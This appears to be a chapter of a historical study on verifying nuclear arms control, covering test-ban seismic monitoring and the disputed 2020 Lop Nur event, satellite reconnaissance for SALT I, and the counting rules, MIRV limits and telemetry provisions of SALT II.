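The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 were in operation in February 2026. Besides seismic stations, the system uses underwater sensors, detectors of very low-frequency sound in the air, and stations that sample the air for radioactive material. Countries had long argued over who could order an inspection. Under the treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve one, and no single country has a veto.

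Member states cannot use these inspections until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. Elsewhere the treaty has wide support. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that a 179th country had recently ratified it.

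The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to SWP, the objections included doubts about verifying a ban in China and Russia and concern about the safety and reliability of American weapons. Better monitoring could have answered only the doubts about verification.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that Trump had given the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and that later statements by senior officials left it unclear whether the order meant nuclear explosions. The energy secretary soon backed away from the announcement. A year later the United States had not carried out a nuclear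 explosion.

On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty. China denied the accusation and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume nuclear testing.

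The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring system, responded the same day. It stated that its stations can detect tests equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more and had detected no event on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test (CTBTO, 2026). Eleven days later, an American official gave the exact time, 9:18 GMT, and a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then reported that its stations had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but that the data were not enough to identify their cause (CTBTO, 2026). The two statements are compatible because stations can detect tremors too weak to identify.

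The clearest recording came from a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. The American official, Christopher Yeaw, saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion (Connecticut Public, 2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR added that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

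SWP goes further and argues that the explosion's large yield strongly suggests it was nuclear. It takes an American estimate that the signal corresponds to 10 tons of TNT and multiplies this by 20 to 40 to allow for decoupling, which gives 200 to 400 tons. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is that large only if the explosion was decoupled, and nobody has established that. The starting figure is also uncertain, since extending the formulas for East Kazakhstan and Nevada down to magnitude 2.75 gives about 5 and 36 tons.

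SWP also suggests that the second event was the collapse of the cavity after the explosion. A collapse would have occurred at the site of the explosion, but the two locations that the CTBTO published are about 59 km apart. Locations calculated from such weak signals may be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the published locations neither support nor disprove the idea.

Other methods have not settled the question. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test on that day, although a hidden test might leave none. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) searched the international stations' data for waves that resembled those of earlier events in the region. This method can detect events about ten times weaker than the standard method can, if they occurred close to an earlier one. It found 30 candidate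 events in three days, most of them during working hours and probably caused by mining or other industry. Lowering the detection threshold therefore brings back the 1959 problem of having many harmless events for each possible test.

An inspection might resolve the dispute, but the United States and China are among the countries keeping the treaty out of force. China and Russia declined the Biden administration's invitation to observe activities at the Nevada test site. In October 2026, the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). The United States is also working on detection. On 30 September, it set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel, which scientists will use to improve their models of decoupled tests (The Straits Times, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment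 aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*).

### The test ban and the three versions of the claim

The 1963 treaty is good evidence for version 2, under which technology decides what an agreement covers, because its scope largely matched what each side could monitor from outside. But the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing underground whatever the instruments could do, which could also explain the treaty's scope. The later agreements help distinguish between these explanations, because version 2 fits neither agreement. The 1974 limit was far above the smallest explosion seismologists could identify, and the 1996 treaty bans explosions far below that size.

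Which version the history of test bans contradicts depends on what a monitoring system must detect. If it must detect every test, no system has ever been good enough, yet most of the world's governments signed a full ban in 1996. That contradicts version 1, the claim that adequate technology is necessary for agreement. If it need only meet the standard of the early 1960s, seismologists had largely met that standard by about 1970, yet governments took another quarter of a century to sign a full ban. That contradicts version 3, the claim that adequate technology is sufficient.

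A weaker form of version 1 still holds. In 1963 the method that could have identified most explosions was not ready, and the belief that seismology was inadequate helped opponents of a full ban. Better instruments would have removed one of their arguments, but would not have changed the minds of those who wanted to keep testing. Much of the progress in seismology also came from monitoring underground tests, which the treaty still allowed.

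## How satellites made the SALT I limits checkable

The United States was photographing Soviet missile bases from orbit while diplomats argued over how many inspectors could look for underground nuclear tests. In May 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit their missile launchers and missile defences, relying mainly on satellites, with no inspections, to check compliance.

### A film camera in orbit

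The first American satellites to photograph the Soviet Union belonged to a programme called Corona. Each carried a camera and a long roll of film, which wound into a capsule after exposure. The satellite ejected the capsule, and an aircraft caught it in mid-air near Hawaii. Transporting and processing the film could take several more days before photo-interpreters in Washington saw it, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files.

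The first successful satellite mission, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. But only 12 of the first 30 missions were productive, according to the CIA's *Corona* (1995), a volume of declassified documents. Failures were becoming rare by 1964, though that year one satellite did not release its film on command, and farm workers in Venezuela later found the battered capsule.

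A satellite camera can cover a wide area coarsely or a small area in detail. Corona searched wide areas for new bases. From 1963 a second type of satellite, Gambit, photographed chosen targets in enough detail for analysts to estimate features such as a missile's range. Hexagon, which first flew in June 1971, was meant to combine Corona's coverage with Gambit's detail. The table draws on the CIA volume, a journal of the NRO (the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites) and Perry (1977). Perry (1977) is part of *Breakout Warning*, a top-secret study for the US arms control agency that the government released in 2025.

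| Satellite | In service | Main task | Smallest object it could distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona | 1960–1972 | Wide search | About 12 m at first, 1.5 m from 1967 |
| Gambit | 1963–1984 | Close detail | About 45 cm by 1970 |
| Hexagon | 1971–1984 | Wide search in finer detail | About 75 cm |

Hexagon photographed a strip 300 miles wide, while a Gambit picture was only five miles across. Gambit would have needed about sixty side-by-side passes to cover one Hexagon strip, so analysts used it only for places where they already knew there was something to see.

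### Why silos are easy to count

Most land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stood in silos, which are deep shafts with heavy lids. Silos cannot move, and building one takes months of clearing land and digging in the open. In an intelligence brief for the President, published by the National Security Archive, analysts counted 43 groups of silos, finished or under construction, for the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. They expected the last group to be ready in early 1971. They could also see that the work was behind schedule, because 28 groups were operational and earlier photographs had led them to expect 31.

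Slow construction also gives satellites many chances to find a site. Suppose clouds hide a given place on half of all missions, independently each time. The chance that six missions all miss it is one in 64, and for twelve missions it is about one in 4,000. The real chance of a miss is higher because some regions stay overcast for weeks, but a silo that takes two years to build is still very hard to hide. In the year to March 1970, six Corona missions found 169 new ICBM silos at existing Soviet bases, and other missions whose name is still secret brought the total to 215, according to the *CORONA Intelligence Value Statement for CIA Backup to the NRO Budget Book* (1970).

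Missile submarines hide at sea, but they are built at known shipyards and return to port. Analysts used Corona satellite photographs to discover that the main Soviet yard for these submarines was at Severodvinsk, on the White Sea. They could then watch for each new class of submarine as it left the yard and follow it to its base.

A 1968 intelligence report stated: "No new ICBM complexes have been established in the USSR during the past year." The CIA's history of Corona explains that analysts could write this only because they were sure the photographs would have revealed any new complex. Verifying a freeze requires the same confidence, because the monitoring state has to establish that nothing has been added.

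However, the statement covered only complexes, which are whole missile bases, and the Soviet Union was adding many silos at the bases it already had. The CIA's *Evaluations of Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment 23rd Revision* shows the same pattern. The number of known complexes remained at 25 while analysts found more single silos under construction inside them, so counting only complexes would have missed the build-up.

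Photographs were also a poor guide to what the Soviet Union would build next. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that forecasts made in the 1960s underestimated the future number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as forecasts made in the 1950s had overestimated it. This mattered less for arms control, because checking a freeze only requires comparing this year's count with last year's.

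### Limits on what a camera could count

SALT I consisted of two agreements, both signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement limited long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited defences against such missiles.

The Interim Agreement limited launchers (silos and launch pads on land, and launch tubes on submarines), not missiles or warheads. A satellite can photograph a silo, but it cannot photograph a spare missile in a warehouse or show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

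| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers on land, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without giving up older ones | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The protocol to the agreement, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), sets the submarine limits. The United States had to dismantle one older launcher for each submarine launcher it added beyond 656, and the Soviet Union had to do the same beyond 740. Each side's total therefore stayed at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

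The agreement forbids either side to start building more land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, but it doesn't say how many each side had. The Soviet figure in the table is an American estimate from the letter in which the Department of State (1972) submitted the agreements to President Nixon. It includes unfinished silos, which the Soviet Union was allowed to complete. The Soviet limit was therefore the number of launchers already built or begun, which the United States knew only from its own intelligence.

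The agreement was also meant to stop the Soviet Union from replacing small missiles with much larger ones. Neither side could convert a silo for a light missile into one for a modern heavy missile such as the SS-9. The delegations agreed that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. They could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union.

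The limit on silo dimensions was harder to check than the number of silos. For a shaft 5 metres across, a 15 per cent increase is 75 cm, about the size of the smallest object Hexagon could distinguish, so analysts would have wanted Gambit's finer pictures. Satellites could also photograph the depth of a shaft only while it was open. The wording leaves some doubt about whether both width and depth could increase. If both could grow by 15 per cent, the volume would grow by about 52 per cent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52), enough for a considerably larger missile.

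The ABM Treaty allowed each country two large, fixed missile-defence sites, one to defend its capital and one to defend a field of ICBM silos. Each site had to lie within a circle of 150 km radius and could have at most 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers. The centres of the two circles had to be at least 1,300 km apart, to prevent the sites from merging into a wider regional defence (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2017). In 1974 the two governments reduced the allowance to one site each. The treaty also banned anti-missile systems at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, so any lawful system would stay where satellites had located it.

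Interceptors are useless without radars to guide them, and a large radar is even harder to hide than a silo, so the treaty limited radars too. Those around the capital had to be within no more than six areas, each at most 3 km across. Future early-warning radars had to be built at the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors inland.

Analysts could not check some of the radar limits from photographs alone. The treaty defined a radar's potential as its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, and it restricted most large radars with a potential above three million. A photograph shows the antenna but not the power, so analysts would have to estimate the power in other ways, such as by recording the radar's signals.

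### Three promises about satellites

Both agreements contain the same three clauses on verification. Each side would use its "national technical means" in a way consistent with international law, would not interfere with the other side's means, and would not use deliberate concealment to impede verification. The ban on interference meant that a government could not, for example, attack or disable a satellite the other side used to check compliance.

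Perry traces the term "national technical means" to a Soviet proposal of November 1961, which offered such means as an alternative to on-site inspection for verifying a ban on atmospheric tests. In 1970 the United States proposed the ban on interference with such means, and the Soviet Union accepted it. Soviet negotiators rejected every American proposal for inspections on their territory and would discuss only a clause under which either side could request a visit and the other could refuse.

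The reference to international law was also a Soviet idea. It means that the ban on interference protects only lawful methods, which the text does not define. The American delegation planned to put on record that current practices were lawful, and the Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent. In February 1972 the Soviet side changed its mind and warned that it would reply that the clause needed no interpretation. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, reported speculation that without the American statement Moscow might later challenge American satellites or listening stations in other countries.

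Soviet negotiators said informally that they accepted satellites but not spy flights like the U-2's. Perry suggests that they may not have realised how little the two differed, since by 1970 Gambit's pictures from space were about as sharp as those a U-2 had taken in 1960. Soviet satellites could distinguish objects of roughly 2 metres, which was close to Corona's performance and good enough to count silos. If Perry is right, the Soviet Union may have accepted the clause partly because it underestimated the American cameras.

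The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its current construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. This clearly worried the United States, which made a separate statement stressing that the clause applied to submarines at their berths or being fitted out. Perry reports that Soviet concealment became more widespread after 1972 and could increase further without breaking the letter of the agreements.

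The ABM Treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet representatives could discuss suspected violations in private. One government could describe what its satellites had detected and ask for an explanation, and the other could volunteer information. The commission had to agree on procedures for dismantling old launchers. It could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

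Private explanations were useful because a satellite could detect digging but not its purpose. The Heritage Foundation's critical 1978 paper, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, lists new Soviet silos among the alleged breaches of the Interim Agreement. The Soviet Union maintained that they were launch control facilities, which the agreement allowed and which would hold crews and equipment instead of missiles. American analysts could not determine their purpose just by counting them.

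### Satellites that neither government would admit to

The phrase "national technical means" allowed both governments to rely on satellites without mentioning them. President Kennedy had made the American programme secret because he feared the Soviet Union would try to interfere with satellites if the United States admitted to spying from space. Richard Helms, the intelligence director, predicted in a talk preserved in CIA's *Strategic Arms Limitation Intel* that a treaty would use such wording. He said Washington and Moscow would both know what it meant and would "avoid a lot of problems by saying it that way".

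The secrecy created a problem at home, because officials could not tell the public why they were sure they could catch a cheater. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a separate, open satellite used only to check arms agreements. The government could use its pictures to accuse the Soviet Union of a violation in public, even if a secret satellite had found the evidence first. Nothing came of the proposal. A memo released by the NRO records one official's view that an open satellite would have some advantages as a credible means of verification, but that proposing it was politically dangerous and serious discussion was premature.

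The question of whether to acknowledge satellite reconnaissance returned when Nixon sent SALT I to Congress. On 8 June 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird urged the White House to do so, pointing out that it was already widely known and that admitting it would make the government's assurances about verification credible. *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) reports that two aides to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, advised against it and that Kissinger refused within days. In 1974 the intelligence director, William Colby, complained that officials asked about verification had to either break security rules or seem evasive.

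President Carter acknowledged the satellites on 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. He needed public support for SALT II, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and others thought the admission would reassure people who wanted a treaty but feared Soviet cheating. The State Department later reviewed the reactions and found that the harm some officials had feared had not occurred. This suggests that Kissinger could probably have made the admission in 1972, though by 1978 the SALT clauses had been in force for six years and the Soviet Union had less reason to object.

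Secrecy could also make the treaty harder to enforce. A Soviet anti-missile radar near Moscow once pointed its beam at an American satellite, which might have counted as interference. The State Department wanted to protest, but the NRO objected because a protest would have revealed that the satellite had recorded the radar's signal.

### Warnings from the satellite agency

Officials at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, thought the negotiators expected too much of its systems. In January 1971 an NRO officer wrote that Coyle needed to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence" about them. A month later Coyle reported that draft studies for the talks contained "patent optimism regarding verification", and complained that other agencies had been describing the satellites' capabilities without consulting the NRO enough. The NRO asked for a formal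 role as a consultant to the group that studied verification.

These officers had little doubt that they could count silos, but they worried about limits on what a weapon could do. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from giving ordinary anti-aircraft missiles the ability to shoot down ballistic missiles, or testing them for that purpose. In August 1972 Lew Allen, a general who managed several NRO satellite programmes, warned that an anti-missile weapon "masquerading" as an anti-aircraft missile would be very difficult to identify in photographs. The Soviet Union could also withhold the radio signals that reveal a missile's performance. The United States had announced what kinds of test it would treat as violations, and Allen took this as a firm obligation to provide the intelligence needed to detect them, although the NRO had received little guidance on how to plan for it.

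In 1969 the NRO was planning four Hexagon and four Gambit missions a year and thought that the most demanding treaty might require six of each, with the extra launches costing $144 million. It launched only three Hexagons a year in 1972 and 1973 and two a year in 1974 and 1975. The Space Review concludes that existing satellites could do the work without extra launches. That conclusion fits the ABM Treaty's simple limits on sites but does not resolve Allen's worry about disguised weapons. Newer satellites also lasted longer, so fewer launches did not mean fewer pictures. However, Perry saw a danger that with few satellites and almost no spares, a single failure could leave a gap in coverage.

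### Did satellites make SALT I possible?

Helms credited the satellites with making SALT I possible. When the CIA opened a classified exhibition on Corona in 1972, he told the audience that confidence in intelligence had enabled Nixon to enter the talks and sign the agreement. Helms had an interest in praising the programme, but the order of events gives his claim some support. In 1965 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency first argued that satellites could adequately verify limits on the number of launchers. By 1967 President Johnson had accepted this as a basis for informal discussions with Moscow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected in 1968 that nobody could be sure of detecting violations early enough to respond, but that August the National Security Council accepted reliance on national means of verification, though it wanted negotiators to seek some inspections.

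Without the satellites, the United States would almost certainly have insisted on inspections, which the Soviet Union had refused for more than a decade except in token numbers. The two sides probably could not then have agreed to limit silos. SALT I therefore fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since satellites made inspections unnecessary.

Satellites alone were not enough for an agreement. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number of missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union rejected it. American satellites could already show that the Soviet Union was far behind. Washington's continued demand for inspections could explain the refusal, but Perry thinks a freeze had no real chance because it would have made Soviet inferiority permanent.

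By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States. American intelligence estimated that it had about 900 ICBM launchers in 1968. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) gives the American total in 1969 as 1,054. The 1972 freeze left the Soviet Union with about 50% more launchers than the United States. The United States kept a large lead in bombers, which the agreement did not limit, and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile.

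By then, a freeze also required little sacrifice from either side. The United States had no new ICBM launchers under construction. According to an American intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault, the Soviet build-up was costly, but the large deployment programmes of the 1960s had "run their course". The ABM Treaty required more restraint, because the United States had to abandon a site it had begun in Montana and both governments gave up the option of a nationwide defence. The wish to save money probably made these concessions more attractive, though it is hard to separate from doubts that such defences would work.

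The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* accepts that satellites made new kinds of limits thinkable, but argues that officials also lowered their standards by assuming that the possibility of detection would deter cheating, or that small violations would not matter. The objection has some force for disguised anti-missile weapons, since Allen himself doubted that photographs would be enough to detect them. It is weaker for silos, because a secret missile force large enough to matter would have required many new silos, and analysts had been finding these by the hundred.

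The prospect of a treaty also helped secure funding for Hexagon, a satellite that would monitor compliance better than Corona could. In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled Hexagon to save money. Helms's staff then showed that the American proposals for SALT relied on Hexagon to provide large-scale search photographs. The government reinstated Hexagon and cancelled a planned crewed reconnaissance station instead. When budget officials tried again to cancel Hexagon that November, the intelligence agencies agreed that they needed it more than ever because the talks had begun. The United States could already count silos well with Corona, so it did not begin SALT relying only on a promised technology.

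## What satellites could not see, and what SALT left out

A satellite could photograph a silo but not the top of the missile inside it. This became a serious limitation around 1970, when the United States was learning to put several warheads on one missile and the Soviet Union was expected to follow.

### Several warheads on one missile

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile sends to separate targets. After the main rockets burn out, a small platform with its own engines releases one warhead, changes course slightly and releases the next. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016). They would help American missiles overwhelm the defences around Moscow and were a cheap way to add warheads without building more launchers.

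MIRVs also made striking first more tempting. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, firing all 1,000 destroys only 500 silos and leaves the attacker with no missiles. If each carries three, 667 missiles can attack every silo and 333 remain in reserve. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its heavy SS-9 missiles by 1978, so that 400 of them could aim 3,200 warheads at the American silos.

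Launcher counts therefore became a poor measure of strength. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union about 650 more missile launchers than the United States. But in June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, estimated that the permitted American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones 3,700.

### The 1970 proposals

A government could check a ban on MIRVs most easily while the weapon was still in development. A flight test takes place in the open, where radars and other instruments can observe the warheads separating. Once a missile is in a silo, only an inspector can count its warheads. Kieninger reports that American officials expected to be able to monitor a test ban from outside, but thought a deployment ban would need on-site inspections. A test ban would have to come before either side had tested enough to have a working weapon. By June 1969 the United States had flown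 seven tests on its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more in the following year.

Gerard Smith, who headed the arms control agency and led the American delegation to SALT, wanted to ban both MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The State Department was also in favour. In March 1970 one of its officials wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970) that a MIRV ban and very low limits on missile defences would best serve American security, and that the delegation should find out what Moscow thought.

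The two governments exchanged proposals in Vienna that spring. The table combines an American summary, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), with an American delegate's recollections from an interview with the broadcaster WGBH.

| | American proposal | Soviet counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

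Each side's proposal allowed the activity that side most needed. The American plan would have banned testing MIRVs but not producing them. The United States had already tested one and could have kept manufacturing and stockpiling them, while the Soviet Union, which had not begun testing, could never have developed one. Under the Soviet plan, which banned production but allowed testing, the Soviet Union could have caught up while American production stopped. The Soviet plan was also almost impossible to verify, because it restricted what happened in factories and silos but did not allow inspectors.

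### Did verification block the ban?

Officially, the United States said that the Soviet Union had refused the inspections a ban required. Kieninger argues that President Nixon and Kissinger demanded inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse. Congress was pressing for a ban, and the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. A proposal Moscow was bound to reject would satisfy Congress without stopping the programme. In October 1969 Nixon had told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line".

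The delegate's account supports this. He recalled that the delegation asked for permission to add a ban on production while keeping the demand for inspections, and that Washington refused. The ban would have removed the most obvious Soviet objection without weakening verification. The State Department's guide to the documents, *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, also shows that Smith asked in May for more freedom to explore Soviet reactions to changes in the American position.

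Later events also make it doubtful that verification was the main obstacle to limiting MIRVs. The chief public argument for MIRVs was that they could penetrate Soviet missile defences. In 1972 the ABM Treaty restricted those defences to 200 interceptors, yet the United States kept its MIRVs. That June, Kissinger told senators that SALT I had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

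Verification was still a problem, particularly for the Soviet Union. Since the United States had already tested a MIRV, a test ban alone could not assure Moscow that American silos contained none. The Soviet Union would have had to accept either inspections, which it opposed, or the risk of undetected MIRVs. Senior Soviet officials told the American delegate that they believed their government would have accepted a test ban anyway, but Kissinger believed it would not have. Nobody made the offer that would have settled this, and Kieninger's evidence comes from American archives. It is therefore fair to say that the White House did not want a ban, but whether the Soviet Union wanted one remains uncertain.

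The United States installed its first MIRVed missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. Kieninger estimates that the Soviet Union then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force, making American silos more vulnerable. Cohen (1973), in *Moving in SALT Outside of SALT*, had thought verification problems would make a MIRV ban hard to enforce. He suggested restricting nuclear tests of new warheads instead, because seismologists could by then detect such tests reliably.

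### The problem of film capsules

American officials also had trouble writing a MIRV test ban that would not prohibit their own spy satellites. In 1969 they considered banning the release of multiple objects in space, but film-return satellites released film capsules that fell back to Earth. Corona and Gambit satellites each carried two capsules, and the planned Hexagon would carry four.

Lew Allen, then a colonel at the NRO, looked for a definition that would separate capsules from warheads. The Space Review describes what he considered:

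- **Timing.** Satellites released about one capsule a week. They could release them faster, so timing alone was not a reliable sign.
- **Drag.** Capsules slowed down high in the atmosphere, while most warheads kept their speed until much lower. But a country could test a MIRV with warheads that slowed down early.
- **Weight.** Capsules varied a great deal in weight, and a MIRV test could use almost any weight.
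- **Propulsion.** Capsules had small rockets to bring them out of orbit, and MIRVs might have their own rockets too.

Allen concluded that none of these features was distinctive enough for a verifiable ban. Another idea was to let each side challenge any change in the other's satellites. An NRO officer pointed out that the Soviet Union could then have challenged the first Hexagon because it had four capsules instead of two.

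Allen was probably right about a ban on releasing objects in space, but negotiators could define the banned activity more narrowly. SALT II later counted a missile as MIRVed if its type had been flight-tested with two or more warheads that could be aimed separately. This definition did not cover satellites. A government might still have cheated by disguising a MIRV test as a satellite flight, but it would have had to develop the missile without normal flight tests. Satellites made a ban harder to draft, but there is little sign that they were the reason it failed.

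### Air-defence missiles

Doubts about Soviet air defences gave the Pentagon another reason to keep MIRVs. Defense Secretary Laird acknowledged in June 1969 that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but by September he opposed one, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defences well enough. Part of the concern was the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile that the Soviet Union eventually deployed around some 110 urban areas. If it had also been able to stop ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union would have had a nationwide missile defence.

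By the late 1960s the CIA had concluded that the SA-5 was meant to shoot down aircraft. Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst, later wrote that the people who thought the Soviet Union could upgrade it were mostly weapons technologists outside the intelligence agencies. In June 1970 a Soviet official said that an upgrade would mean replacing virtually every component. This reassured Stevens, though the official had an obvious interest in saying it.

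The United States had said it would treat certain tests as violations. These included firing an anti-missile interceptor from an anti-aircraft launcher, and testing an anti-aircraft missile or radar against an incoming warhead or together with parts of a missile-defence system.

In 1973 American intelligence found signs that an SA-5 radar had tracked ballistic missiles during tests. The Soviet Union maintained that the ABM Treaty allowed radars to track missiles for safety and measurement. The State Department reported that the activity stopped soon after the United States raised the issue, and that nobody had observed a test of the SA-5 missile itself against a ballistic missile. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviet Union had already run more than a dozen radar tests, perhaps enough to learn what it wanted. Both points may be true. American intelligence could detect the activity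 much more easily than it could establish its purpose, and Soviet engineers kept whatever they had learned before the United States complained.

The US arms control agency concluded from such cases that limits on the number of weapons are usually easier to verify than limits on their quality. Harris, who quotes the agency in *Breakout*, a secret study from the mid-1970s, thought this difference tempted negotiators to limit what they could count, even when something else mattered more to the military balance.

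### Mobile missiles

A missile on a truck or train is hard to count because it can move between photographs. Suppose a satellite photographs 40 launchers in one region and, three weeks later, 30 in another. There may be 70 launchers, or only 40, if 30 of them moved. Analysts could narrow the range by photographing both regions at once, but clouds and limited film made this difficult over a country as large as the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s, the NRO worried that searching for mobile missiles would require it to cover huge areas repeatedly.

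SALT I did not restrict mobile missiles. The United States said it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but that statement did not bind the Soviet Union, which then developed two related mobile missiles. The SS-16 could reach the United States. The SS-20, aimed mainly at Europe and Asia, used the SS-16's first two stages, so adding a third stage could give it intercontinental range.

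SALT II dealt with this problem by restricting production and testing as well as deployment. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, or to produce its third stage. A protocol, reprinted in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, also banned both sides from deploying mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, or flight-testing missiles from them, until the end of 1981. After that, mobile launchers would count towards the same totals as silos. The ban was temporary partly because the United States wanted to keep the option of building its own mobile missiles, which would be harder for Soviet MIRVs to destroy.

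### Counting by type

SALT II also included a counting rule that avoided the need to see inside a silo. If a country had ever tested a type of launcher with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as carrying them, except those used only for tests and training. The text appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979).

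| What each side could have | Limit |
|---|---|
| All strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
| MIRVed missile launchers, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missile launchers | 1,200 |
| MIRVed missile launchers on land | 820 |

Satellites could not photograph how many warheads a missile carried, so the rule relied on two things that other countries could observe, the type of launcher and its test history. If a country had 100 launchers of a type it had tested with MIRVs, all 100 counted, even if 40 held single-warhead missiles. This overstated the number of MIRVs, but it meant that a country gained nothing by falsely claiming that a missile had only one warhead. At two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, launchers for single-warhead and MIRVed missiles looked much alike, so the negotiators agreed to count them all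 as MIRVed. Any new or substantially altered launcher for MIRVed missiles had to look different from other launchers.

The treaty also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry, based on the largest number in any test. For the Soviet RS-20, known in the West as the SS-18, the limit was ten. During a test, every manoeuvre to aim and release a warhead counted, even if the missile did not release one. Otherwise engineers could have practised releasing 14 warheads while dropping only ten.

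SALT II corrected a weakness in the limits on silos too. Under SALT I the Soviet Union had replaced the SS-11, a missile of about 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100, without breaking the limit on silo dimensions. SALT II limited the increase in a silo's volume to 32 per cent, which is what a 15 per cent increase in width alone would produce (1.15² ≈ 1.32). It also limited the weight of missiles. SALT I had relied on an American estimate of Soviet launchers, but for SALT II the two governments agreed on a shared database of their forces.

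These rules made a limit on MIRVs verifiable, but the limit was loose. The Soviet Union declared 608 land-based MIRVed launchers in 1979 and could still add about 200 more. A ban on flight-testing a decade earlier might have prevented MIRVs altogether.

### Telemetry and the listening posts in Iran

The rules depended on observing missile tests closely. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel pressure to engineers on the ground. Other countries can also record these signals, called telemetry. Analysts can use them to estimate how much a missile can carry and to recognise the manoeuvres that release warheads. The United States collected Soviet telemetry from ships, aircraft, ground stations near the Soviet border and, from 1970, a satellite called Rhyolite.

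The Soviet Union began encrypting some of the telemetry from its missile tests in the 1970s. SALT II let each side encrypt test data except when this would impede verification. The exception was hard to apply because American officials who objected to an encrypted signal would have to argue that it contained data needed to verify the treaty, although they could not read it. Identifying the signal would also reveal what American stations could intercept. START I solved this problem in 1991 by banning most encryption of telemetry and requiring each side to give the other recordings of this data.

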